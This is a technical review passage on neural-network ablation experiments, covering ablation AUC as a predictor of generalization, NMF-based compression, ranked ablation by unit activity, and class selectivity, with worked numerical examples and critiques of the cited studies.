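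The second decision was which training settings to use. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. AUC and test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914. They then drew random subsets of 48 combinations and checked how often the combination with the highest AUC was among the best by test accuracy. The last column below gives the chance that a random pick from the 48 would succeed.

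| Target | Choosing by AUC | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| The best combination | 13% | 2% |
| One of the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| One of the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen combination's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below that of the best combination, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. So someone without a validation set would usually have missed the best combination but found one nearly as good. AUC did little to distinguish between the top five combinations. If choosing by AUC had picked each of the five equally often, it would have picked the best about 17% of the time.

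Accuracy measured on a validation set also has sampling error. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.1 points with 1,000 images and about 0.5 points with 5,000. AUC would therefore be most attractive when there are too few labeled examples to hold many out, as Morcos and colleagues suggest. But they tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have at least 50,000 training images, so it's unclear how well it would work with a small training set.

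The subsets also came from the same 192 networks, and two subsets of 48 share 24 combinations on average. The percentages therefore describe this one collection of networks and do not show how much the results would vary in a new one. Some combinations may also have trained badly. A network that has not fitted its training data starts its ablation curve low and usually does poorly on test data, which would raise the correlation, but training accuracy would be enough to identify such a network without any ablation.

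If AUC and test accuracy peak at similar learning rates, AUC can help choose a rate, even if the learning rate drives both and robustness does nothing for generalization. But someone without a validation set can't check whether the peaks coincide on a new task. Using AUC to choose other settings could also be misleading. For example, dropout protects networks against ablation up to the dropout rate even when all their labels are shuffled, so choosing a dropout rate by AUC might favour robustness to ablation over generalization.

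A related method has done well in a test that accounts for training settings. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, plot training accuracy against the strength of a disturbance. Instead of removing filters, they blend each image, or its activations inside the network, with another example. Write *A*(*t*) for the accuracy at strength *t*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality, is equivalent to

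Gi = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − *t*) *A*(*t*) d*t*

The Gi-score is zero for a network that stays perfect throughout. The factor (1 − *t*) gives more weight to accuracy under weak disturbances, so the score can distinguish curves with the same area. For example, the two earlier curves both have an area of 0.55, but the straight decline has a Gi-score of 0.30 and the steep fall between 0.4 and 0.6 has a Gi-score of 0.23.

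Schiff and colleagues tested their scores on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The competition measured how much information a score gives about the generalization gap beyond what the training settings give. Their scores beat the winning entry on most of the eight tasks, so a robustness curve can contain information that the settings don't. The results varied a lot between tasks, though. With blends of images from the same class, the Gi-score got 41.75 on one task and 0.84 on another, where higher means more informative. Scores based on blending also predicted generalization better than scores based on the other disturbances they tried, including random noise, so these results don't show that removing filters would work as well.

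### Batch normalization and the AL2 penalty

Morcos and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalization, using four networks of each kind and ten random orders of removal. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust. This fits the overall pattern, since batch normalization often improves generalization too, but it is another case where one design choice could affect both robustness and generalization.

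The benefit did not appear in a later experiment with wrong labels. El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (*AL2*, 2020) trained convolutional networks on MNIST after replacing 75% of the labels with wrong ones. They ablated the layer just before the classification layers, increasing the share of activations set to zero in steps of 10%. After 100 passes through the data, the AUC was 0.351 with batch normalization and 0.354 without it. After 700 passes, it was about 0.15 for both networks. The network with batch normalization also fitted the wrong labels sooner, which may have cancelled out any protection. After 300 passes, its training loss was 0.30, compared with 0.89 for the plain network.

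The main purpose of that experiment was to test AL2, a penalty on the size of the activations in that same layer. During training, the network minimizes

classification loss + λ × (size of the activations)

The penalty weight λ starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% with each pass through the data until it reaches 5, after about 65 passes. It then grows by 1% per pass. The penalty is weak early in training and strong later, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorize individual examples.

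AL2 greatly raised both test accuracy and AUC by the end of training, but here the two partly measure the same thing. A network that learned only the true digits would match 25% of the labels it was given, so an AUC near 0.8 is possible only if the researchers scored accuracy against the true labels. The curves therefore start near the test accuracy instead of near 1. The plain network ended with 25.8% test accuracy, so its AUC had to be low, and it was 0.15.

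The networks trained with dropout are more informative, because their test accuracy was similar with and without AL2 for the first 300 passes.

| Passes through the data | Test accuracy, dropout only | Test accuracy, dropout and AL2 | AUC, dropout only | AUC, dropout and AL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.1% | 94.4% | 0.817 | 0.785 |
| 200 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| 300 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 0.762 | 0.788 |
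| 400 | 92.7% | 94.8% | 0.704 | 0.783 |
| 700 | 55.4% | 91.7% | 0.414 | 0.716 |

After 300 passes, the network with AL2 had the higher AUC but slightly lower test accuracy. El Helou and colleagues take the higher AUC as evidence that this network generalizes better than its test accuracy suggests. But if generalization means accuracy on new data from the same source, test accuracy measures it much more directly than AUC does, and ranking these two networks by AUC puts them in the wrong order.

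AUC may be more useful for early stopping than for comparing two finished networks. Without AL2, it fell from 0.817 to 0.762 between 100 and 300 passes, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy then collapsed, so AUC may have picked up memorization before test accuracy fell. This is one training run, though, and the researchers needed true labels to compute the curve, so someone who had only the wrong labels could not have used it in this form.

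### Robustness during delayed generalization

Some networks memorize their training data long before they begin to generalize, a pattern called grokking. Researchers can therefore track the robustness of a single network as it moves from memorizing to generalizing. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a network with 256 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 53. They trained it on half of the 2,809 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

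At intervals they froze the weights and tested the network with dropout at rates from 0 to 0.9. The resulting "dropout robustness curve" resembles a cumulative ablation curve, but dropout picks a new random set of units each time instead of adding to the ones already removed. It also commonly scales up the remaining activations to compensate for the missing ones.

For the first 500 or so passes through the data, test accuracy was near zero at every dropout rate. After 1,000 passes it had begun to rise, but even a little dropout reduced it. After about 1,500, dropout rates below 0.2 made little difference, and accuracy did not fall substantially until the rate reached 0.5. So the network started to get new sums right before it could do so reliably under dropout. Perhaps its early correct answers scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small disturbance could change the output.

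Salah and Yevick also ran the test 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.3 and measured how much the accuracy varied. The variance was close to zero during memorization, rose sharply when generalization began, and fell back once test accuracy reached its maximum. They suggest using this rise to forecast grokking. But some of the pattern is arithmetic, because if accuracy averages *m* over the repeated tests, its variance can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), which is small when *m* is near 0 or 1. The variance can therefore grow only once test accuracy under dropout has begun to rise, and by then test accuracy without dropout shows that the network is generalizing.

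The test data also can't show how robustly the network had stored the training sums. The flat curve during memorization shows only that the network could not yet do new sums. The most important comparison for ablation would come from measuring the same curves on the training pairs, which would show whether the network was fragile while it memorized and became robust as it generalized.

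## Removing the most active directions first

Nearly all the curves so far come from removing units in a random order. Removing the most active parts of a layer first can reverse the finding of Morcos and colleagues, so that networks that generalize lose accuracy faster than networks that memorize. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) reports such a reversal in an appendix. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2021) uses the same effect to estimate the generalization gap.

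### Factorizing a layer's activations

Collins and his coauthors feed a batch of images to a network and write one layer's activations as a table *A*, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. In a convolutional layer, each position in each image gets its own row, so 50 images with 4 by 4 feature maps give 800 rows. They then approximate the table by the product of two smaller ones:

*A* ≈ *UV*, where *U* has *k* columns, *V* has *k* rows, and neither contains a negative number

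This method, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), looks for the *U* and *V* that minimize the sum of squared errors. Each row of *V* is a pattern of activity across the units, and the matching column of *U* records how strongly that pattern appears in each row of *A*. Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Deep Feature Factorization for Content-Based Image Retrieval and Localization*, describe *V* as "what" is in an image and *U* as "where" it is. With *k* = 3, for example, they get three heatmaps for photographs of the Taj Mahal, one for each pattern. Each pattern is a direction in activation space and usually involves many units.

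Principal component analysis (PCA) minimizes the same squared error but allows negative numbers, so it can fit a table with fewer patterns.

Excluding negative numbers suits ReLU layers, where each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). The layer acts on a batch of images as a single linear function if every image switches on the same units, but not if they switch on different ones. One way to measure the variety in which units switch on is to count the fewest rectangles that cover all the "on" entries of *A* and no "off" entries, where a rectangle is any set of rows crossed with any set of columns. This count can't exceed the non-negative rank, the smallest *k* for which *UV* equals *A* exactly, because each pattern adds positive numbers inside one rectangle and no negative numbers can cancel them.

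Finding the exact non-negative rank of a large table is computationally very hard. Collins and colleagues therefore replace the layer's activations with the approximation *UV* for a range of values of *k*, running the rest of the network and recording the accuracy each time. The area under the curve of accuracy against *k* summarizes how well the network tolerates compression.

Each batch contains images from a single class. In a 2019 thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Collins expects a network that generalizes to give similar images similar activations in its deep layers, because it has to discard variation that is irrelevant to the class. A network that memorizes individual images can't discard information as easily.

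To see how this affects the factorization, suppose two networks each have a layer of three units and receive three images of one class.

| | Activations in the generalizing network | Activations in the memorizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Image 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Image 3 | 3, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 4 |

The single pattern (1, 2, 1), with strengths 2, 1 and 3, reproduces the generalizing network's activations exactly. Reproducing the memorizing network's activations takes three patterns. Their best approximation with *k* = 1 keeps the 6 and sets every other entry to zero, so only image 1 keeps its signal.

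If we delete the leading direction instead of keeping it, all three images lose their signal in the generalizing network, but only image 1 does in the memorizing one. The generalizing network therefore does better than the memorizing one when we keep only the leading direction, and worse when we remove it.

### Keeping only the leading directions

Collins and colleagues trained 60 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ten at each of six levels of label randomization. Each network had 11 convolutional layers, with the same filter counts as the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, and reached perfect training accuracy. For each class, the researchers took a batch of 50 images and compressed one layer at a time. In deep layers, networks trained on more random labels lost much more accuracy at small values of *k*.

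Up to the first layer of the third block, networks trained on partly random labels looked much like networks trained on true labels. Most of the difference appeared between that layer and the second-to-last convolutional layer. In the last convolutional layer, all the networks grouped images with the same label together, which they had to do to fit their training data. Networks trained on fully random labels went through the same stages in earlier layers, so they looked like outliers in comparisons at a single layer. This may be one reason ablation curves don't always follow the fraction of shuffled labels, since ablating a fixed set of layers may reach different stages in different networks.

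The researchers next compared NMF with PCA and random ablation, applying each to the last three convolutional layers. Random ablation again separated the networks by how much they had memorized, which supports the 2018 finding, but less clearly than NMF did. PCA was less useful because a few directions were enough to restore good accuracy even in networks that had memorized a lot. NMF was also sensitive to memorization on three other datasets, including one of urban sounds.

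To see whether the methods work without artificial labels, the researchers trained 96 more networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels. These differed in batch size, weight decay and optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. The area under the NMF curve correlated with test error at −0.82, compared with −0.61 for random ablation. The paper prints the correlation for PCA as "-.064", which is almost certainly a misprint for −0.64, because the researchers list PCA ahead of random ablation.

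Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for 67% of the variation in test error for NMF and 37% for random ablation. With 96 networks, such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The relationship for random ablation is weaker than the Spearman correlation of 0.914 that Morcos and colleagues found between AUC and test accuracy. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different kinds of correlation and varied different training settings. But they suggest that the usefulness of ablation AUC depends on which networks one compares. A common cause could explain part of the correlation, as it could for the 2018 result.

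Collins and colleagues also tested early stopping in three training runs on true labels. Each run lasted 10,000 updates with 100 images per update, or 20 passes through the data, and test error started to rise after about five passes. The first peak of the NMF area almost coincided with the lowest test loss. They plotted random ablation for the same runs but did not report how far either method missed the best stopping point. Three runs are too few to estimate that.

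Compression sometimes raised accuracy. In VGG-19, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the three deepest convolutional layers were compressed on batches of 50 training images from each of 50 classes. At small *k*, the network classified these batches better than it did without compression, which the paper calls denoising. However, each batch contains only one class, so compressing it makes an unusual image look more like the others in its class, and this alone could correct some mistakes. The method needs no test data, but it does use labels to form the batches. Across the 50 classes, the NMF area correlated at 0.78 with accuracy on test images.

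### Deleting the leading directions

In the appendix, Collins and colleagues removed the approximation and kept the remainder. If *Ã* is the approximation with *k* patterns and *W* contains the next layer's weights, the next layer computes

max((*A* − *Ã*)*W*, 0) instead of max(*AW*, 0)

The paper tested this on CIFAR-10, Urban Sounds and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with patterns from both NMF and PCA. It reports that the networks without induced memorization were the most vulnerable. Morcos and colleagues had interpreted such networks as relying less on single directions. The paper argues instead that generalizing networks are robust to losing random directions but not to losing specific important ones.

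The caption of the plot contradicts the text. Its heading calls the directions "more important for networks with induced-memorization", but its last clause agrees with the text that deleting them harms memorizing networks less. The caption also describes memorizing networks as the most robust to random ablation, which is the opposite of the paper's main result. Changing "with induced-memorization" to "without" in both places would make the whole caption agree with the text, so the authors probably mixed up the two words.

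The experiment has two other weaknesses. First, *A* − *Ã* is negative wherever the approximation is too high, but a ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers. Part of the damage could therefore come from giving the next layer inputs unlike any it received in training, as in Li and Janson's account of spoofing. Second, the researchers compared deleting important combinations of units with deleting random single units. These directions differ in kind as well as importance, and the researchers did not try deleting random combinations.

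### Ranking units by their activity

Zhao and colleagues avoid the second problem by removing whole units, as in the original procedure. For one class at a time, they rank the *M* units of a layer by total activation on images of that class. They then ablate the units in order, once starting with the most active and once starting with the least active, and measure accuracy on that class's training images. *T*(*n*) is the accuracy after removing the *n* most active units, and *B*(*n*) is the accuracy after removing the *n* least active.

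When they remove the most active units first, accuracy falls until the network can no longer recognize the class. When they start with the least active, accuracy stays level or rises slightly for a long time, then drops abruptly. They mark a turning point on each curve:

*n*₁ = the smallest *n* for which *T*(*n*) is at or below chance

*n*₂ = the *n* at which *B*(*n*) is highest

So *n*₁ is the number of top units whose loss destroys the network's ability to recognize the class, while *M* − *n*₂ is the number of top units that are enough for its best accuracy. Both numbers should be small if a few units do most of the work. The first of their two key quantities, ζ (zeta), is the average of the two as a share of the layer:

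ζ = (*n*₁ + *M* − *n*₂) / 2*M*

The second, κ (kappa), is the area between the curves:

κ = (1/*M*) Σ |*B*(*n*) − *T*(*n*)|, summed over *n* = 0, …, *M*

A low ζ and a high κ both mean that the class depends on few units. The researchers average each quantity over all classes.

Consider again two networks with 100 filters each, where one uses 10 filters and the other uses 60. Suppose the filters in use are the most active ones and accuracy falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to how many of them are removed. Random removal takes, on average, the same share of the used filters from both networks. But removing the ten most active filters takes all the filters the first network uses and only a sixth of those the second uses. The two quantities are as follows, with *n*₂ taken as the last point at which accuracy is highest.

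| | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | ζ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network using 10 filters | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Network using 60 filters | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In this simple case κ is always 1 − ζ, so the second quantity adds no information. Zhao and his coauthors found that in real networks κ only tends to fall as ζ rises, and the relationship is not linear.

In their main experiment, they ablated only the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of the VGG16 network. They trained the network on CIFAR-100 with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the labels randomized. As the randomized fraction increased, the first turning point came later, the second came earlier and the area between the curves shrank. More memorization therefore made the network more robust to losing its most active units, which is the opposite of the random-order result.

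Which network is more robust depends on the order of ablation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the least active units first, networks trained on true labels kept their accuracy longer, as they did under random removal in 2018. These networks lost accuracy sooner only when the most active units were removed first.

### How much of the fit comes from corrupted labels?

The researchers then tried to estimate the generalization gap from the two quantities alone. They used 80 VGG16 networks that differed in the fraction of corrupted labels and in batch normalization, dropout, momentum, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. All had nearly perfect training accuracy, and their test errors ranged from 0.294 to 0.987. The model was linear:

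estimated gap = *a*ζ + *b*κ + *c*

Fitting *a*, *b* and *c* to 72 of the networks gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.979 with those networks' true gaps. For the other eight, the squared errors added up to 0.023, which means a typical error of about 5 percentage points. The typical error on the eight held-out networks stayed below 7 points in all 100 repetitions with different random splits. An earlier method based on margins, or how far examples lie from the boundary between classes, had a correlation of 0.75 and a typical error of about 25 points.

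These errors are small compared with the range of gaps, but the corrupted labels account for much of that range. A network trained on fully random labels gets about 99% of the test images wrong, because there are 100 classes. A measure that only detected the fraction of corrupted labels would therefore correlate strongly with the gap across all 80 networks. The paper reports no separate fit for the networks trained on true labels.

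If the gaps were spread evenly between 0.294 and 0.987, their standard deviation would be 0.20, and a correlation of 0.979 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose the gaps of the networks trained on true labels had a standard deviation of only 0.05, a figure we invented for illustration. Errors of the same size would then mean a correlation of just under 0.6 among those networks. With an error of four or five points, we could detect heavy memorization but could not choose between two good networks.

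Zhao and colleagues got similar results with MobileNet and a 34-layer residual network, but those experiments included corrupted labels too. For their ImageNet experiment, they trained five VGG16 networks on only true labels, starting from the standard recipe and removing or weakening one or two training techniques at each step.

| Network | Change from the one above | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
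|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (standard recipe) | 0.732 | 0.657 | 0.075 |
| B | No data augmentation | 0.730 | 0.600 | 0.130 |
| C | No momentum | 0.818 | 0.543 | 0.275 |
| D | Less dropout | 0.828 | 0.444 | 0.384 |
| E | No dropout or weight decay | 0.978 | 0.374 | 0.604 |

Across these five networks, the correlation with the gap was 0.998 for ζ and 0.967 in absolute value for κ. The linear model also matched the gaps closely, but that is easy with three adjustable coefficients and only five networks to fit.

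In the table, training accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with the gap across the same five networks, so one could have estimated the gap almost as well without ablating anything. This was not possible on CIFAR-100, because every network had nearly perfect training accuracy. We can therefore learn little from the ImageNet result about how much ζ would add to simpler measures. The result is still useful evidence about the reversal, because the networks with larger gaps relied on more units even though all five learned from true labels.

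### Redundancy and concentration

The random and ranked results are compatible if, in networks that generalize, several units carry the same information and a small share of the units carries all the necessary information. Random removal mainly measures the first property, redundancy, and ranked removal mainly measures the second, concentration.

The earlier example of copied features shows how a network can be both. Each network has 100 filters. The generalizing network uses 30 of them, with three copies of each of 10 features, while the memorizing network uses 60, with one filter for each of 60 features. The example again assumes that the filters in use are the most active.

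| Filters removed | Features left in the generalizing network | Features left in the memorizing network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 88% | 50% |
| The 30 most active | 0% | 50% |
| The 60 least active | 100% | 67% |

The copies offer no protection once the experimenter has removed all 30 filters, and ranking by activity leads straight to those 30.

The reversal may appear only partway along the curve. If the 30 filters are about equally active, so that their order is effectively random, removing the first 15 destroys 11% of the generalizing network's features and 25% of the memorizing network's. The curves cross after about 21 removals. Ranking two networks by a single measurement early in the ranked curve could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by turning point.

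Copies offer even less protection when an experimenter deletes a direction, as Collins and colleagues did. Suppose three units always have the same activation. Removing one leaves two copies of the signal, but deleting the direction they share removes the signal from all three. This would explain why the generalizing networks in that study tolerated the loss of random units but not of leading directions. The redundancy that Doimo and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation, since so many interchangeable neurons probably share a few directions.

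The weights of trained networks can also be concentrated in a few directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks trained on true and random labels using effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions a layer's weights use substantially. Inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. The pattern was similar in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network for sequences). The suggested explanation is that real classes share structure, which the network can store in a few directions.

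Zhao and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a memorizing network needs many more active units. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) seems to conflict with this, because it reports that label noise reduced the share of hidden units active on a test image. The small example with three images shows how both could be true. The generalizing network activates all three units for each image, while the memorizing network activates only one, but a different one each time. In the memorizing network, the class as a whole therefore depends on three separate patterns instead of one. This makes the number of units active on one image a poor guide to how many directions a class needs.

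In language models, targeted removal can do more damage than random removal. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in another model. Setting 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, all of them Rosetta neurons, sharply worsened its predictions of text. The damage was disproportionately large compared with zeroing the same number of other neurons drawn at random from the same layers. In vision-language models, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons by a mix of activation and gradient (how strongly the loss responds to a change in the neuron) and removes them from the top until the model collapses, which closely resembles finding *n*₁.

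The most extreme case casts doubt on what *n*₁ measures. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion weights whose performance collapsed suddenly, not gradually, when the researchers masked 3 of its 1.1 billion neurons. Probably either the rest of the network needs those neurons' output to function at all, or masking them produces states that later layers cannot handle. A low *n*₁ can thus come from a few points of failure rather than from the model concentrating its work in a few neurons. The second turning point doesn't have this problem, because *M* − *n*₂ counts units that are enough to do the task on their own. None of these language-model studies compares memorizing networks with generalizing ones, so they don't test the reversal.

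A ranked curve also depends on how well the ranking identifies the parts that matter, and size is an imperfect guide. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, examined individual weights, not filters. Disturbing the largest 10% of weights reduced image classifiers' accuracy by 45–80% under some kinds of disturbance, while disturbing random weights reduced it by 3–7%. But when they ablated weights one at a time to find the 10% whose removal did the most damage, at most about a quarter of those were also among the largest 10%, compared with the tenth expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

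The same could be true of filters, because a filter can be very active on every class without helping to distinguish them. If generalizing and memorizing networks differ in how closely a filter's activity matches its importance, their ranked curves will also differ, even if both networks are equally concentrated. Ranking filters by the information they carry about the class avoids part of this problem.

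## Which filters matter: damage by class and by layer

A ranked ablation curve depends on the score used to order the units. One possible score is activity, and another is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of image than to others. Neuroscientists have long studied neurons that are selective in this way, and researchers who visualize artificial networks have found units that respond mainly to one kind of object. In the second half of their 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on these units and found that it does not. This started a dispute about whether single units are worth studying.

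### Class selectivity

They passed the test images through a trained network and averaged each unit's activation over the images of each class. For a convolutional unit, they first averaged over the whole feature map. They then computed

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the unit's average for the class that activates it most and *r* is its average over all the other classes. For example, a unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

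A unit can have low selectivity and still carry a lot of information about the class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, the average number of bits by which a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

| Unit | Class selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| On for one class only | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| On for five of the ten classes | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |

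The less selective unit halves the number of possible classes for every image. The more selective unit identifies its own class perfectly, but for the other 90% of images it rules out only that class.

The researchers ablated one unit at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss. In an MNIST network with 128 neurons in each hidden layer, selectivity and damage had a Spearman correlation of only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had little effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

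When the correlation was calculated separately for each layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. Removing units from early layers also did more damage than removing them from later ones, and selectivity rose with depth in the convolutional networks.

The formula could partly explain the weak relationship. Selectivity is a ratio, so a feature map that averages 0.01 on trucks and 0 on everything else scores 1, even though removing it would probably change very little. Many such maps would lower the correlation. Units that never activate raise it, because they score 0 and removing them does no damage.

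Selectivity is a poor way to find the filters that matter most, but Morcos and colleagues don't conclude that all units matter equally. Some filters do matter more than others, and pruning researchers can partly predict the damage from removing one by adding up the absolute values of its weights. This sum had no relationship with selectivity in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

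### Are selective units harmful?

Batch normalization makes networks more robust to random ablation. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained without it had a large share of highly selective feature maps. In networks trained with it, the feature maps were substantially less selective but carried more mutual information about the class. This is possible because a unit that responds to several classes is less selective but can be more informative, as in the invented units above.

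The researchers suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units may be misleading. The evidence for harm is weak. Batch normalization changes a network in many ways, so lower selectivity need not be the reason for any improvement. Removing a harmful unit would improve the network, so a unit that does little damage when removed is dispensable rather than harmful.

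Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and note that selectivity for features such as edges may behave differently. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which ablating orientation-selective filters in shallow layers hurt classification more than ablating unselective ones.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide what a unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also measured accuracy for each class. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and on Places, which has 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

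One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points for the class "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

Every class has the same number of validation images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. The two drops add up to 38 points, which lowers the average by 38 / 365 ≈ 0.10 points, or about half of the total fall. Even if accuracy on ten classes fell to zero, that would lower overall accuracy by less than 3 points.

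Other units show the same pattern as the bed unit. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in that last convolutional layer, ablating the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

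Some of this could be chance, because there are only 200 validation images per class and the largest of 365 changes would look big even if ablation affected the classes at random. But the most damaged classes closely matched what each unit responds to, whereas the classes that improved slightly had no meaningful connection to it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared removing single units with removing random directions. They rotated the axes of a layer's activation space at random, so that each new axis mixed many units, then set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit did, so losing an arbitrary direction does not fully explain the concentrated damage from removing a unit.

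Next, they removed several units for each class, one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal did the most further damage to that class's accuracy. In the last convolutional layer, removing five of the 256 units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten (about 4%) lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect. This search is bound to find more damage than random removal does, and it exaggerates the damage somewhat because it uses the same images to choose the units and measure the damage. But since random removal had so little effect, this can hardly account for a 40-point drop.

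A cumulative ablation curve also averages over classes. A ten-class network whose accuracy has fallen to 70% might be getting 70% of every class right, or all of seven classes and none of the other three. Averaging over random ablation orders makes the difference even harder to see, because the network may lose accuracy on different classes first under different orders. Plotting a separate curve for each class and each order would show the difference.

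Measuring damage class by class also changes the conclusion about selectivity. Zhou and colleagues agreed with the 2018 result that more selective units tend to matter less for overall accuracy, but they found that removing more selective units does greater damage to the worst-hit class. A selective unit contributes mainly to a few classes, so removing it can severely reduce accuracy on those classes while barely changing average accuracy.

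Selectivity also helps predict which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, it correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38% of the units. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

They also tested whether regularization spreads this class information over more units. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet left its accuracy about the same but reduced the damage that removing a single unit could do to the class it affected most. Applying dropout to half the feature maps in the last convolutional layer reduced that damage much more, but overall accuracy was 2% lower, and units in the previous layer became more important to particular classes, apparently to compensate. Reducing the network's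 reliance on specialized units did not improve accuracy in either case, which is some evidence against the idea that selective units are harmful.

### Ranking across layers and within a layer

Another problem with the 2018 correlations is that they pool units from different layers. Amjad and colleagues showed that a score can look useless in a pooled ranking even when it works well within each layer.

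The experiments used cumulative ablation because removing a single neuron often has almost no effect in a highly redundant network. Each experiment ranked the neurons by a score, removed them from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and measured test error. If the score reflects importance, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more.

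Two of their scores measure information about the class. They treated each ReLU neuron's output *t* as either on or off. For each class *y*, they compared how often each output occurs on images of that class, P(*t* | *y*), with how often it occurs overall, P(*t*):

*D*(*y*) = Σ P(*t* | *y*) log₂ [P(*t* | *y*) / P(*t*)], summed over *t* = on, off

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. Mutual information is the average of *D*(*y*) over the classes, weighted by class frequency. Amjad and colleagues call the largest *D*(*y*) for any class KL selectivity. In the earlier example, the unit that is on for one class has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits, and the unit that is on for five has 1 bit.

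The fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250 or 500. Each result is an average over 50 networks (35 for CIFAR-10) with different random starting weights, so it depends much less on chance in a single training run.

They first ranked all the hidden neurons of the MNIST networks together. Removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than random removal, the opposite of what a measure of importance should produce. The effect was mild in networks trained with weight decay and severe in those trained with dropout. KL selectivity did slightly better than random order on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

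First-layer neurons detect general features, and each carries little information about the class. Second-layer neurons combine those features into more class-specific ones, so each carries more information about it. In the networks trained with dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the class than any second-layer neuron. Removing neurons from the bottom of the pooled ranking therefore eliminated almost the whole first layer before any of the second, which can't function without input from the first.

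Amjad and colleagues then ranked the neurons within each layer separately, and the result changed. In ReLU networks, removing neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity generally did more damage than random removal, and removing those with low scores did less. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a relationship that holds within each one.

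| Layer | Mutual information of three neurons | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more informative neuron does more damage, with a rank correlation of 1. Across all six neurons, the correlation is −0.54, because neurons in the second layer have higher scores but removing them does less damage.

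The same thing probably contributed to the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found, since their convolutional networks also had more selective units in later layers, and removing units from early layers did more damage. But it can't be the full explanation, because they also found negative correlations within early layers, though none within later ones. Amjad and colleagues found mostly positive relationships within layers in a different kind of network.

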